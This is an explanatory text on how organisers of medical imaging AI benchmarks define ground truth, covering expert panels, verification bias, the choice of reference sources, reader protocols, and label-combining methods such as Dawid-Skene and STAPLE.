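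A panel should define "majority" before it sees any results. Suppose one expert marks all three criteria as met, a second marks only the first two, and a third marks only the last. Each criterion has two votes out of three, so the video passes if the organisers count votes criterion by criterion, as this challenge did. It fails if they count the experts who judged the whole view safe, because only one did. Xiang and colleagues found 11 training videos that passed even though only one expert had marked all three criteria.

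The challenge ranks algorithms on how well they recognise the criteria in individual frames. Xiang and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to turn those results into a verdict on the operation, which a surgeon needs before placing a clip. Settling what the criteria mean was an achievement, but a panel also has to agree on the decision that the algorithm will support.

### Objections to expert agreement

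A panel can agree on recommendations that are wrong. In Metrics Reloaded, Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which metrics are best in a given case. They relied on the Delphi process, public feedback and worked examples from biology and medicine. These methods are good for finding gaps and unclear instructions, but they can't show that an algorithm with a high score will help patients. Agreement between panels also adds little if the same people sit on them. *SAGES consensus recommendations on surgical video data use, structure, and exploration* (Eckhoff, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) shares three contributors with Metrics Reloaded, including Lena Maier-Hein.

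Researchers should later test the panel's choices against outcomes. For software that outlines organs before radiotherapy, they could time how long clinicians spend correcting each algorithm's outlines. If the agreed metric ranks the algorithms very differently from the correction times, the panel should reconsider it. Such tests are harder when the outcome is rare. If three in 1,000 gallbladder operations led to a bile duct injury, a set of 1,000 videos would contain about three injuries, far too few to compare algorithms. Expert agreement may then be the best evidence available for years, and the panel should say so in the benchmark's documentation.

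Panels may also favour the metrics their members already use. The Metrics Reloaded consortium deliberately started from common metrics and changed them where it saw a need, partly because nobody had tested the newer ones as thoroughly. It sometimes rejected the usual choice, as it did for grading the severity of a disease. Researchers mostly used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa for this, but the consortium preferred expected cost, which assigns a penalty to each type of mistake. Expected cost was known in speech recognition, and the consortium added it to the framework because of the public feedback. This is a good reason to show a draft to people from other fields before the final vote.

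Senior members can dominate a panel, and just over half of this one were professors. Anonymous rounds help because a junior statistician can reject a professor's proposal without being identified. They don't help in workshops and group meetings, where people can see who is speaking. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe surveys that members answered individually, but they don't say whether the answers were anonymous.

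Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, are more open about the limitations of their process. They brought 29 researchers together for three days and chose a workshop over a Delphi process because they wanted new ideas more than a summary of existing opinions. They report that the sessions weren't anonymous, that the funder required a bias towards senior people, that the organisers contributed to the results, and that no patients took part. Reporting these limitations helps readers decide how much weight to give the conclusions, although it doesn't remove them.

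An overall voting threshold gives clinicians little protection when they are a small minority. If they make up 7% of a panel, a proposal they all oppose can still pass with 93% of the vote. Metrics Reloaded had a separate biomedical group to represent users' needs, which gave clinicians a say in the drafts but no power to block them. A benchmark panel could require a majority within each profession as well as overall. Five clinicians could then block a proposal that 48 engineers support, which seems reasonable for a question about how much harm a missed cancer does, but less so for one about how to extract a boundary from pixels.

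Panels should also publish the reasons for dissent, since the percentage of votes doesn't show them and they can alert organisers to problems worth checking. In the Metrics Reloaded vote, the main dispute was over metrics that measure calibration alone. Some members objected that a well-calibrated score doesn't necessarily give a particular patient's risk. For example, an algorithm that assigns a 5% risk of cancer to everyone in a group where 5% have cancer is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the patients who have cancer from those who don't. These members wanted to rely on scores such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which improves when an algorithm can make that distinction.

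Finally, experts can agree on a definition that readers can't apply consistently. A small pilot can reveal this. Several readers independently label perhaps 30 cases using the draft definition, and the panel looks at where they differ. For example, a pilot of the CheXTemporal labels might have shown how often readers disagreed about "stable", and the researchers could then have revised the definition and tested it on new cases. The pilot should include some readers who didn't help write the definition. An annotation school that admits only people who agree with one another will produce more consistent labels, but it will also make the definition seem clearer than a surgeon from outside the school would find it.

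## Choosing what counts as the correct answer

After a panel agrees on what a pneumothorax is, it still has to find out which patients had one. It could have radiologists read the X-rays again, take the answer from the hospital's reports, or look for a CT scan from the same day. For a slower disease, it could wait to see what happened to the patients or ask them how they feel. These sources often give different answers for the same image, so the panel has to specify in the truth criterion which source determines the correct answer.

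| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Cost | Bias it brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reading the same image | What a specialist can see | Disease that doesn't show, or that specialists overlook | Many hours of specialist time | Favours algorithms that share the readers' habits |
| Routine clinical report | The conclusion doctors acted on, often with the patient's history | Findings nobody thought worth mentioning | Low, apart from extracting the labels | Reflects the question the referring doctor asked |
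| A more informative test | Disease that is faint or invisible on the image | Whatever the test samples badly, such as a tumour beside the needle | High, sometimes with a risk to the patient | Only some patients have the test |
| Follow-up | Disease that came to light later | Slow disease that never did | Years of waiting | Doctors watch some patients more closely than others |
| Symptoms or outcome | What matters to the patient | Disease without symptoms | Questionnaires or long-term records | Includes causes outside the image and unequal access to care |

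### Experts reading the same image

Expert readings are the usual source for outlines, since there is rarely another way to find an organ's edge in a living patient. They also suit benchmarks for software meant to take over part of a radiologist's current job. But a benchmark based on expert readings can't show that an algorithm is better than the readers. If the algorithm finds a tumour that every reader overlooked, the benchmark counts it as a false positive.

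Readers' labels also depend on the conventions of their profession. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses plasma cells, which multiply in the blood cancer myeloma. These cells range gradually from normal to abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently. Neither side is simply wrong, as with the two Boston protocols for the caudate.

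This matters less when treatment depends on the convention itself. The World Health Organization's criteria for diagnosing myeloma require at least 10% clonal plasma cells in the marrow, so the diagnosis depends partly on how someone counts the cells. An algorithm that counts the way haematologists do is useful to them, even if some cells have no true label.

Expert readings are least reliable on hard images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs on a public collection of magnified skin images and picked out 190 that all of them had misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their majority diagnosis agreed fairly well with the collection's labels on the 80 (kappa 0.61), but hardly better than chance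 on the 190 (0.08). The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the misclassified images.

The contrast is probably larger than it would be with a random control group, because the researchers chose control images that were easy for the networks. Blur or poor quality also made 18 of the 270 images hard to diagnose. Still, if a benchmark's organisers had used these dermatologists' diagnoses as the ground truth, many of the 190 images would have had different labels.

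### The routine clinical report

Organisers can label thousands of images cheaply by using radiology reports, which the hospital has already paid for. Like the routine readings in PI-CAI, these reports often draw on the patient's history and colleagues' advice. But radiologists write them to answer the referring doctor's question, so one who is checking the position of a chest drain may not mention an old rib fracture. If the organisers treat every unmentioned finding as absent, an algorithm that correctly detects the fracture is marked wrong.

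Extracting labels from radiology reports adds errors of its own. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56,953 questions about brain MRI scans, takes some of its answers from these reports. At first, the extraction software recorded phrases such as "no midline shift" as positive findings. In 220 patients with a tumour on one side of the brain, the side in the report matched the side in the image data only 49% of the time. An algorithm that located every tumour correctly would therefore have scored at about chance on questions about sides. The researchers suspected that the reports and image files followed different left-right conventions or came from different processing stages, and they removed those questions.

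Neither fault depends much on the radiologists' skill, and a clinician can find both by comparing a few dozen labels with the images. Without this check, a very large set of report labels can be worse than a small set of careful readings.

### A stain for the cancer cells

CAMELYON16, a challenge on finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, started from routine reports and then used a better test. The algorithms worked on slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard dyes in pathology. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, describe how the organisers made the reference standard:

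1. They took a first label for each slide from the hospital's pathology report.
2. A lab technician and a doctoral student examined all 399 slides and outlined the metastases.
3. One of two expert breast pathologists inspected every outline.
4. Where the H&E slide was unclear, they looked at the next slice of tissue, stained for cytokeratin, a protein that makes breast cancer cells stand out in a lymph node.

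Dutch hospitals already had to use the cytokeratin stain when a pathologist found nothing on the H&E slide, so the reports for apparently clear slides should have included the stain's results. Litjens and colleagues note that pathologists make few mistakes with this stain, though they can still miss a metastasis.

The challenge could show an algorithm outperforming people who looked quickly at the H&E slides because its reference didn't rest on a quick look. The review *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.884 for the best of 11 pathologists working under a time limit. The time limit makes the comparison unequal, but if the pathologists' hurried readings had been used as the correct answers, the challenge could not have shown this difference.

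The organisers of CAMELYON16 and its successor, CAMELYON17, later reviewed slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the reference, and corrected 3 of the 1,399 labels. This check takes little work, and other organisers should copy it. However, it can't find wrong labels that the best algorithms agree with, and it tends to raise the scores of the algorithms that prompted the corrections.

### Pathologists disagree too

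Doctors treat the examination of tissue under a microscope as the gold standard for diagnosing skin cancer. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience to classify 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. Each pathologist worked alone, using digital slides and clinical information, and chose between invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, nevus (a mole) and other diagnoses.

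All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). Non-invasive melanoma was the hardest class, with all eight agreeing on only 10 of 73 lesions. Thin invasive melanomas were also difficult. Of the 103 that were no more than 1 mm thick, 34 had no majority, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones. Skin cancer screening mostly finds thin melanomas, so a screening benchmark's labels would be least certain for the lesions where accuracy matters most.

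The panel's final label differed from the hospital pathologist's diagnosis in 118 cases (14.9%). An algorithm that matched the panel perfectly would therefore score 85.1% on a benchmark that used the hospital diagnoses, and it might score lower than one that had learned the hospital pathologists' diagnostic habits. "Confirmed by histopathology" is too vague for a truth criterion because it omits how many pathologists examined each case and what they did when they disagreed.

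One hospital's diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, while the rates at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare ranged from 17.5% to 19.3%. The hospital requires a second pathologist for every melanoma diagnosis and routinely uses extra stains on suspicious lesions. Both practices probably help, but the hospital also often examined ambiguous lesions with a laser microscope before surgery, and its patients may have been easier to diagnose.

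Agreement among pathologists doesn't establish who was right. When fewer than five pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, the most experienced one decided, and that pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others. Following the patients would settle some of these cases, but surgeons may already have removed the lesion that would have spread.

### Answers that people can't see in the image

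A better test can reveal disease that the algorithm's image doesn't show. Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *TriALS*, faced this problem in a challenge on outlining liver lesions. Doctors usually inject a contrast agent before a liver CT to make lesions stand out, but Egyptian hospitals often run short of it. The organisers wanted algorithms that could work on scans without contrast. They collected 150 cases in which the patient had one scan before the injection and three after it, which let them make two reference standards for the scan without contrast:

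- The *visible* reference contains the lesions that annotators outlined on that scan.
- The *combined* reference merges the outlines from all four scans, after software has aligned them and a consultant has checked the result.

The combined reference contained 45% more lesion volume than the visible one in the Egyptian cases, 29% more in the Chinese cases and 24% more in the cases from a separate test hospital. The combined reference is closer to what is in the patient's liver, which is what a doctor wants to know. But an algorithm scored against it loses marks for failing to outline something that no radiologist could see on the same scan.

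To allow for this, the organisers ranked teams on 11 metrics against the visible reference but only six against the combined one. They dropped the three surface distances, the volume difference and the overlap error, because the exact edge of an invisible lesion means little and small alignment errors would distort it. They averaged each team's ranks on the two references to produce the final ranking.

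This change was sensible but didn't go far enough. Elbatel and colleagues call the six remaining metrics "detection-oriented", but two of them are Dice scores, which depend on the outline just as the overlap error does. Two others count a lesion as found only if the intersection over union is above 0.5. An algorithm that marks a lesion in the right place but at the wrong size therefore loses points on four of the six metrics.

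The best team entered in both 2024 and 2025. Its Dice score on the Egyptian test cases rose from 0.429 to 0.471 against the combined reference but stayed at 0.55 against the visible one. Elbatel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm had learned from the contrast scans where hidden lesions tend to be, and had not become better at detecting visible lesions. That may be true, but a rise of 0.04 is weak evidence for it, because there were only 28 cases and the confidence intervals for the top method's scores at each hospital were 0.13 to 0.27 wide.

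Radiologists can even disagree about which lesions are visible. When two radiologists separately outlined lesions on 16 scans without contrast, their outlines had an average Dice of 0.574, and one radiologist did not outline two-thirds of the lesions that the other marked. The benchmark's annotators also started from software outlines, which the organisers had copied from whichever scan showed the lesion best. The annotators may have found lesions on the scans without contrast because these outlines had already shown them where to look.

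Some of NeuroQA's answers come from sources other than a reading of the scan. Abbasi and colleagues divide its 203 question templates into 131 that a person could answer by looking at the scan and 72 whose answers depend on measurement software, clinical tests or patient records. Two resident doctors, one in radiology and one in neurosurgery, answered 100 of the questions using a viewer that showed the brain from three directions. They averaged 50.0% correct on the 62 questions from the first group and 42.1% on the 38 from the second.

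Abbasi and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of the doctors as scoring below chance on the second group. In the category they single out, both doctors scored 28.6%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Across all yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the doctors averaged 48.9%, while random guessing would give 39.5%. The more worrying figure is 49.4%, which a program could score without using any images by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

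With so few questions, the eight-point gap between the two groups could also be chance. The 50.0% is harder to dismiss, because doctors were supposed to be able to answer these questions. One likely reason for it is that the benchmark uses the dataset's median as the cut-off for questions such as whether the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces) are enlarged for the patient's age. This balances the yes and no answers, but it can label about half of a group of healthy people as having enlarged ventricles. A doctor who uses the ordinary clinical meaning will get many of them wrong.

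Questions that people can't answer by eye may be worth keeping, because the image may still contain the answer. For example, a computer can measure the volume of a brain structure from a scan far more precisely than a doctor can estimate it. This isn't true of every question in the second group, since some diagnoses rest partly on the patient's history and laboratory tests, which no algorithm can be sure of recovering from an MRI. Organisers who take the correct answer from outside the image should report such questions separately and shouldn't assume that a score of 100% is attainable.

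### Verification bias

Doctors often give the most informative test only to patients who already look ill. A man whose prostate MRI looks suspicious has a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue samples with a needle, but a man whose MRI looks clear usually doesn't. Verification bias is the error that results when a patient's chance of getting the ground-truth test depends on the image or on someone's reading of it.

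Suppose 1,000 men have an MRI and 300 of them have significant cancer. The radiologist flags 270 of the 300, and also 210 of the 700 men without it. Only these 480 men have a biopsy. An algorithm flags 280 of the 300, including 25 of the 30 that the radiologist missed. It also flags 210 of the 700 men without significant cancer, 120 of whom the radiologist flagged too. The scores depend on what the organisers do with the 520 men who had no biopsy.

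| Treatment of the 520 men | Radiologist's sensitivity | Algorithm's sensitivity | Radiologist's specificity | Algorithm's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their true state is known | 90% | 93% | 70% | 70% |
| Organisers leave them out | 100% | 94% | 0% | 43% |
| Organisers count them as healthy | 100% | 94% | 71% | 68% |

The algorithm finds more cancers than the radiologist for the same number of false alarms. But with either shortcut, the radiologist appears to find every cancer, because the reference doesn't count the missed ones as cancers. If the organisers count the 520 men as healthy, the 25 extra cancers that the algorithm finds become false positives.

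Restricting a study to patients who had the better test doesn't solve the problem, as *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) illustrates. All 959 men in the analysis had a biopsy, and 830 of them (86.5%) had significant cancer. Radiologists correctly cleared only 27 of the 129 men without significant cancer, a specificity of 20.9%. The men's doctors mostly had good reasons to suspect cancer, so this figure would be a poor estimate for everyone who has a prostate MRI.

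Organisers could get a fairer estimate by arranging biopsies for a random sample of the men who looked healthy. In the example, biopsies of 52 of the 520 men would find about three cancers, which suggests about 30 in the whole group. But an estimate based on three cancers is imprecise, and the biopsies would expose men to pain and a risk of infection when their own care didn't require a biopsy.

### Biopsy plus follow-up in PI-CAI

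In the PI-CAI challenge, Saha and colleagues combined tissue results with at least three years of follow-up (median five years), so men who had no biopsy could stay in the test set. A man counted as positive if tissue showed cancer of grade group 2 or higher, on a five-step scale of how aggressive the cells look.

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, break down the sources of truth for 360 of the PI-CAI test cases:

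| Source of truth | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only, no biopsy | 61 | 17% |
| Systematic biopsy (samples from all over the prostate) | 126 | 35% |
| Biopsy aimed at a suspicious area on the MRI | 47 | 13% |
| Both kinds of biopsy | 78 | 22% |
| The whole prostate, after surgery | 48 | 13% |

Follow-up alone determined the correct answer for 46% of the men at one Dutch centre and for none at two others. If an algorithm's specificity differs between those centres, the cause could be the scanner, the patients or how each centre determined the correct answer.

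Another 52 of the 360 men had grade group 1 cancer. The benchmark counts them as negative because it is meant to test detection of clinically significant cancer. Grade group 1 cancers carry a low risk, and PI-CAI's organisers defined them as clinically insignificant. A benchmark for detecting any prostate cancer would have to label these men, 14% of the total, as positive.

Follow-up reduces verification bias without removing it. A man with a clear MRI is less likely to have a biopsy in the next three years, so any cancer he has is less likely to be found. Three years may also be too short to reveal a slow-growing tumour, and a fast-growing one that began after the scan could be wrongly counted as a miss. Because organisers have to wait for follow-up, their newest test images are already several years old when the benchmark opens.

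A truth criterion should therefore state what happens during follow-up. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI* gives an unusually clear rule based on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer. A man with a low-suspicion MRI counted as negative if his PSA took more than three years to double. If it doubled faster, he counted as negative only if a second MRI showed nothing suspicious or led to a biopsy that found no cancer. Anyone can apply this rule and get the same labels. Its weak point is the second MRI, because a cancer that doesn't show on MRI could be missed both times.

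PI-CAI's organisers have since planned a larger test in which they can't follow up every patient. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, which uses patients from three clinical trials. About 33%, 67% and 59% of the patients in these trials have neither tissue nor follow-up results. The last two are screening trials, where most men are healthy and have no reason to have a biopsy.

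The protocol therefore drops diagnostic accuracy as the main measure. The researchers will instead compare the AI's results with the diagnosis each man received. That diagnosis comes from a tissue sample if there is one, and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists who agree. The AI passes if it agrees with these diagnoses as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of five percentage points.

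This keeps every patient in the study, and the protocol explains the reason for the change. But the change also affects which question the study can answer. If the AI finds a cancer that the expert radiologists missed in a man without a biopsy, the comparison counts it as a disagreement. The result can therefore show that the AI could stand in for a radiologist, which matters to a health service short of radiologists, but not that the AI finds more cancer. To test whether it does, the researchers plan a secondary analysis that estimates the missing biopsy results statistically, and its findings will depend on their assumptions about the men who had no biopsy.

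### Patients' pain as the truth

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the five-point Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on signs such as a narrowed joint space and bony spurs. Patients from underserved groups report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Some researchers therefore suspected that part of the pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

In 2021 researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tested this by changing the correct answer. In the study, described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they trained a neural network to use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 for validation. The pain scores came from a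 standard questionnaire about each knee.

They then measured how much the gap in pain between racial groups shrank when they compared patients with equally severe arthritis. It shrank by 9% when they used radiologists' grades to measure severity, and by 43% when they used the network's predictions.

The network had only the X-ray to work from, so the image must contain information related to pain that the grade leaves out. Some of that information might be indirect, since a network can pick up features that are common in a group that reports more pain, even if they don't cause the pain. More than half of the gap also remained. But a benchmark that used the grades as truth could not have revealed the problem, because an algorithm that copied the radiologists perfectly would have scored 100% while underrating the same patients' knees.

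Pain is also a difficult target because part of what patients report has little to do with the knee in the image. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (2018) found that X-ray features identified people with consistent knee pain better once the researchers had removed participants with pain all over the body. Pain scores would therefore add noise to a benchmark that tests whether an algorithm measures joint damage. But if the purpose is to decide whose knee needs treatment, leaving pain out is a bigger mistake than accepting that noise.

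Five years later, researchers still build algorithms to reproduce the grade. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) calls the scale the gold standard, but reports that agreement between readers ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 across studies. Others predict later events instead. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* (2026) tries to predict whether patients about to have one knee replaced will need surgery on the other within five years. An operation is easier to verify than a grade or a pain score. But it also depends on whether the patient wanted surgery and could get it, so this target could bring back the unfairness the pain study exposed.

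### From a clinical purpose to a truth criterion

An organiser who has written a purpose statement can work towards a criterion by answering these questions in order.

1. **What must be true of the patient for the algorithm's answer to be right?** For emergency triage it is an untreated pneumothorax now. For prostate MRI it might be a cancer that needs treatment, which excludes some cancers.
2. **Which source comes closest to establishing that?** If the software should reproduce a specialist's reading, use specialists. If it should find what they miss, the answer has to come from somewhere else.
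3. **Could the image contain the answer?** Have a few clinicians try to answer from the image alone. If they can't, find out whether a measurement could, and score the hidden cases separately.
4. **Who doesn't get the better test, and why?** Count these patients before choosing a metric. If the image decided who was tested, plan follow-up or a random sample, or change the question.
5. **How much can change between the image and the test?** A pneumothorax can grow within hours, while a prostate tumour may barely change in months.
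6. **Whose illness does the source record badly?** Compare the labels with symptoms or outcomes in different groups of patients, especially if the labels come from an old grading scale.
7. **Which cases will stay unresolved?** Give them a label of their own, so that nobody quietly turns "unknown" into "healthy".

A benchmark for software that helps decide which men with a raised PSA can safely skip a biopsy might use this criterion: "A case is positive if tissue taken within six months of the MRI shows cancer of grade group 2 or higher. It is negative if no such cancer appears in that time or in three further years of yearly PSA tests, with a biopsy for any man whose PSA doubles. It is indeterminate if the man misses the tests or the biopsy, or if such cancer first appears after six months." If the rule is written down, a urologist can object to the six-month limit, or a statistician to the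 number of indeterminate cases, before anyone labels a scan.

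## Combining the readings of several clinicians

Organisers who use expert readings as ground truth need a protocol for collecting the readings and a rule for combining them into one label or outline per case. They should fix both before anyone reads an image. Otherwise they can try several rules and keep the one that gives a favoured algorithm the best results.

### Who reads, and what they know

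The protocol should describe the readers in enough detail for another team to recruit similar ones. In the Egyptian study *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists with at least three years' experience graded each retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. All three had taken the same online British course and passed its exam. These details are more useful than "experienced readers" because other researchers can send their own readers on the course.

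Readers who train together learn the same habits. *Accuracy and reliability of retinal photo grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Islam, 2017) describes two graders in Bangladesh who learned from the same retinal specialist and then compared some of their grades with those of a grader in Australia. Training like this should make graders more consistent, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

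Organisers also have to decide whether readers see the patient's history. A radiologist who knows that a man had a collapsed lung yesterday may call a faint line on today's film a pneumothorax, and ignore the same line in someone else. This is fine if the label is meant to be the best available diagnosis. If it is meant to record what the film shows, the history should stay hidden, because the algorithm may not have it. In either case, all readers of a film should get the same information.

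Blinding means hiding information that could sway a reader. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a comparison of three retinal cameras, the ophthalmologists didn't know which camera had taken a photograph or what grade their colleague had given it. Readers for a benchmark also shouldn't see the output of any algorithm that might be tested on it.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 graders from a national screening programme, but its reference standard depended partly on the grades being tested. For images that specialists hadn't reviewed, the researchers accepted the grade if the algorithm and the programme's grader agreed on it. This saved specialists' time, but if both missed the same disease, both were scored as correct.

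### Instructions with pictures

Readers also need written instructions that turn the truth criterion into something they can apply to an image. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested how much these matter. They chose 234 frames from videos of keyhole surgery and asked people to outline the surgical instruments. The annotators were 156 employees of four labelling companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each annotator received one of three sets of instructions:

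| Instructions | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Common situations, with examples in words |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Also counterexamples and some rare situations |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | Also annotated example images |

Each of the five providers labelled every frame four times under each set, producing 14,040 annotated images. The researchers compared the outlines with an existing high-quality reference and counted any outline with a Dice score of zero as a severe error.

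The extended text made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by between 13.6% and 52.3% compared with the extended text. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times those with the minimal text. Pictures didn't significantly improve how well annotators outlined the instruments they found. The main benefit was that annotators overlooked fewer instruments in difficult images, such as dark images or those where instruments crossed.

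The set with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. But lengthening the text from 168 to 446 words had not helped, so the pictures are the likelier explanation for the improvement. A more serious limitation is that most people can recognise a metal instrument without medical training. Pictures may help less when two pathologists disagree about whether a cell looks abnormal. The lead researcher's employer, a labelling company, paid for the annotations, although the main comparison was between instructions, not companies.

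In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) used 57,648 instrument outlines to test whether a supervisor's check catches the mistakes that poor instructions cause. Experienced staff at the labelling companies checked every outline and corrected it where they thought necessary. With either of the longer sets of instructions, this left the median Dice score unchanged at two of the four companies and raised it by less than 2% at the others. The checkers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so they probably couldn't correct misunderstandings they shared. An organiser with a fixed budget should therefore pay for pictures of difficult cases before paying for a second check.

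Organisers should also publish the instructions they give readers, because otherwise nobody can tell which rule the readers applied. In a 2022 study, Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of the eligible MICCAI competition tasks from 2020 and 2021 reported no instructions.

### Votes, senior readers and discussion

The simplest rule is a majority vote among an odd number of independent readers. It takes little effort, and anyone with the individual readings can reproduce it. But it gives a hesitant guess the same weight as a confident diagnosis, and it can't settle a case where three readers choose three different grades. The camera study took the median grade, which works for ordered grades such as mild, moderate and severe, but not for unordered categories such as cyst, tumour and abscess.

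In arbitration, a senior reader decides the cases on which the others disagree. In the Egyptian study, this was one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience. Arbitration takes little of the senior reader's time, but they never see the cases that the others got wrong in the same way. Suppose two readers each find 80% of positive cases and make their mistakes independently. Both will miss the same 4% of positive cases, so the final sensitivity can't exceed 96% even if the senior reader is always right. If the senior reader finds 90% of the disputed positive cases, the final sensitivity is 92.8%. A majority vote among three such readers would find 89.6% of positive cases.

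The third option is for the readers to label every case independently, then discuss the cases they disagree on until they reach agreement. Discussion lets one reader point out a lesion that the others missed. This option takes the most time, and a junior reader may give in to a senior one, much as in the panel meetings that Delphi rounds are meant to replace. Papers use "adjudication" for both arbitration and discussion, so benchmark organisers should document which one they used.

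### Estimating each reader's reliability

A vote gives a specialist and a trainee equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each reader is, even when nobody knows the correct answers. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the underlying model, in which each case has a hidden true label and each reader has a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label. For yes-or-no questions, the table reduces to the reader's sensitivity and specificity. The model also assumes that, among cases with the same true label, readers make mistakes independently of one another.

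The procedure alternates between two calculations:

1. Use the current estimates of the readers' reliability to calculate the probability that each case is positive.
2. Use these probabilities to re-estimate each reader's sensitivity and specificity and the share of positive cases.

It repeats both until the numbers stop changing. Organisers can start from a majority vote or from a guess at each reader's reliability.

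Suppose reader 1 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, while readers 2 and 3 have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. Half of all cases are positive. Reader 1 calls a case positive and the other two call it negative. If the case is really positive, the probability of these three answers is

0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152

and if it is really negative, the probability is

0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245

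Because positive and negative cases are equally common, the probability that the case is positive is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.0245), or 86%. A majority vote would have labeled it negative. If all three readers had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, the same answers would give a probability of 20%, and the model would also label the case negative.

In the second calculation, this case counts as 0.86 of a positive case and 0.14 of a negative one. With p for the probability that a case is positive, a reader's new sensitivity is

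sensitivity = (sum of p over the cases the reader called positive) / (sum of p over all cases)

Specificity uses 1 − p and the cases the reader called negative. For sensitivity, Reader 1 gets 0.86 of a correct positive, and the other two readers each get 0.86 of a miss.

### When readers share an error

The method depends on the readers making their mistakes independently. Suppose that readers 2 and 3 trained together and always give the same answer, while reader 1 is right every time. The readers label 100 cases as follows.

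| Cases | Correct answer | Reader 1 | Readers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 20 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 10 | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| 50 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

With the same starting values as before, the first round gives the 20 positive cases in the second row an 86% probability of being positive. But readers 2 and 3 agree so often that their estimated reliability rises, and in the next rounds the probability drops to 77%, 61%, 31% and 7%, and then below 1%. The method finally rates readers 2 and 3 as perfect and gives reader 1, who made no mistakes, a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 71%. It also gets 30 of the 100 labels wrong.

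A majority vote would get the same 30 labels wrong, but the statistical method does more harm because it also gives the mistaken readers the highest reliability scores. An organiser who used those scores to choose readers for the next benchmark would drop the only good reader.

Readers can share errors because they trained at the same institution, for example, and Renjie He (2026) warns in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* that the method then becomes overconfident. Measures of agreement have the same weakness. In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) suggest using agreement between readers to estimate the point beyond which matching a reference more closely becomes meaningless, but they note that systematic errors make this estimate too optimistic. Adding readers from the same hospital won't solve the problem, so organisers should recruit from several hospitals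 and, where possible, check a sample of the labels against biopsies or another independent source.

### Merging outlines

*Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) introduced a method for combining outlines that is analogous to Dawid and Skene's method for labels. STAPLE treats every voxel as a separate case. It estimates one sensitivity and one specificity for each reader, and the probability that each voxel belongs to the structure. ITK, a software library for medical images, includes a version that outputs these probabilities. Organisers can convert them into an outline by keeping the voxels with a probability of at least 0.5.

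Most voxels in a scan are usually background that no reader would include. Readers look similarly reliable because they agree on all of these voxels, so STAPLE gives them similar weights. The 2026 analysis by He, which builds on work by Van Leemput and Sabuncu, shows that STAPLE then does little more than keep every voxel that at least a certain share of the readers included. In simulations with seven or more readers, the outlines from STAPLE and from such a rule matched with a Dice score above 0.99. The required share fell as low as about 32%, so STAPLE could include voxels that two-thirds of the readers had left out.

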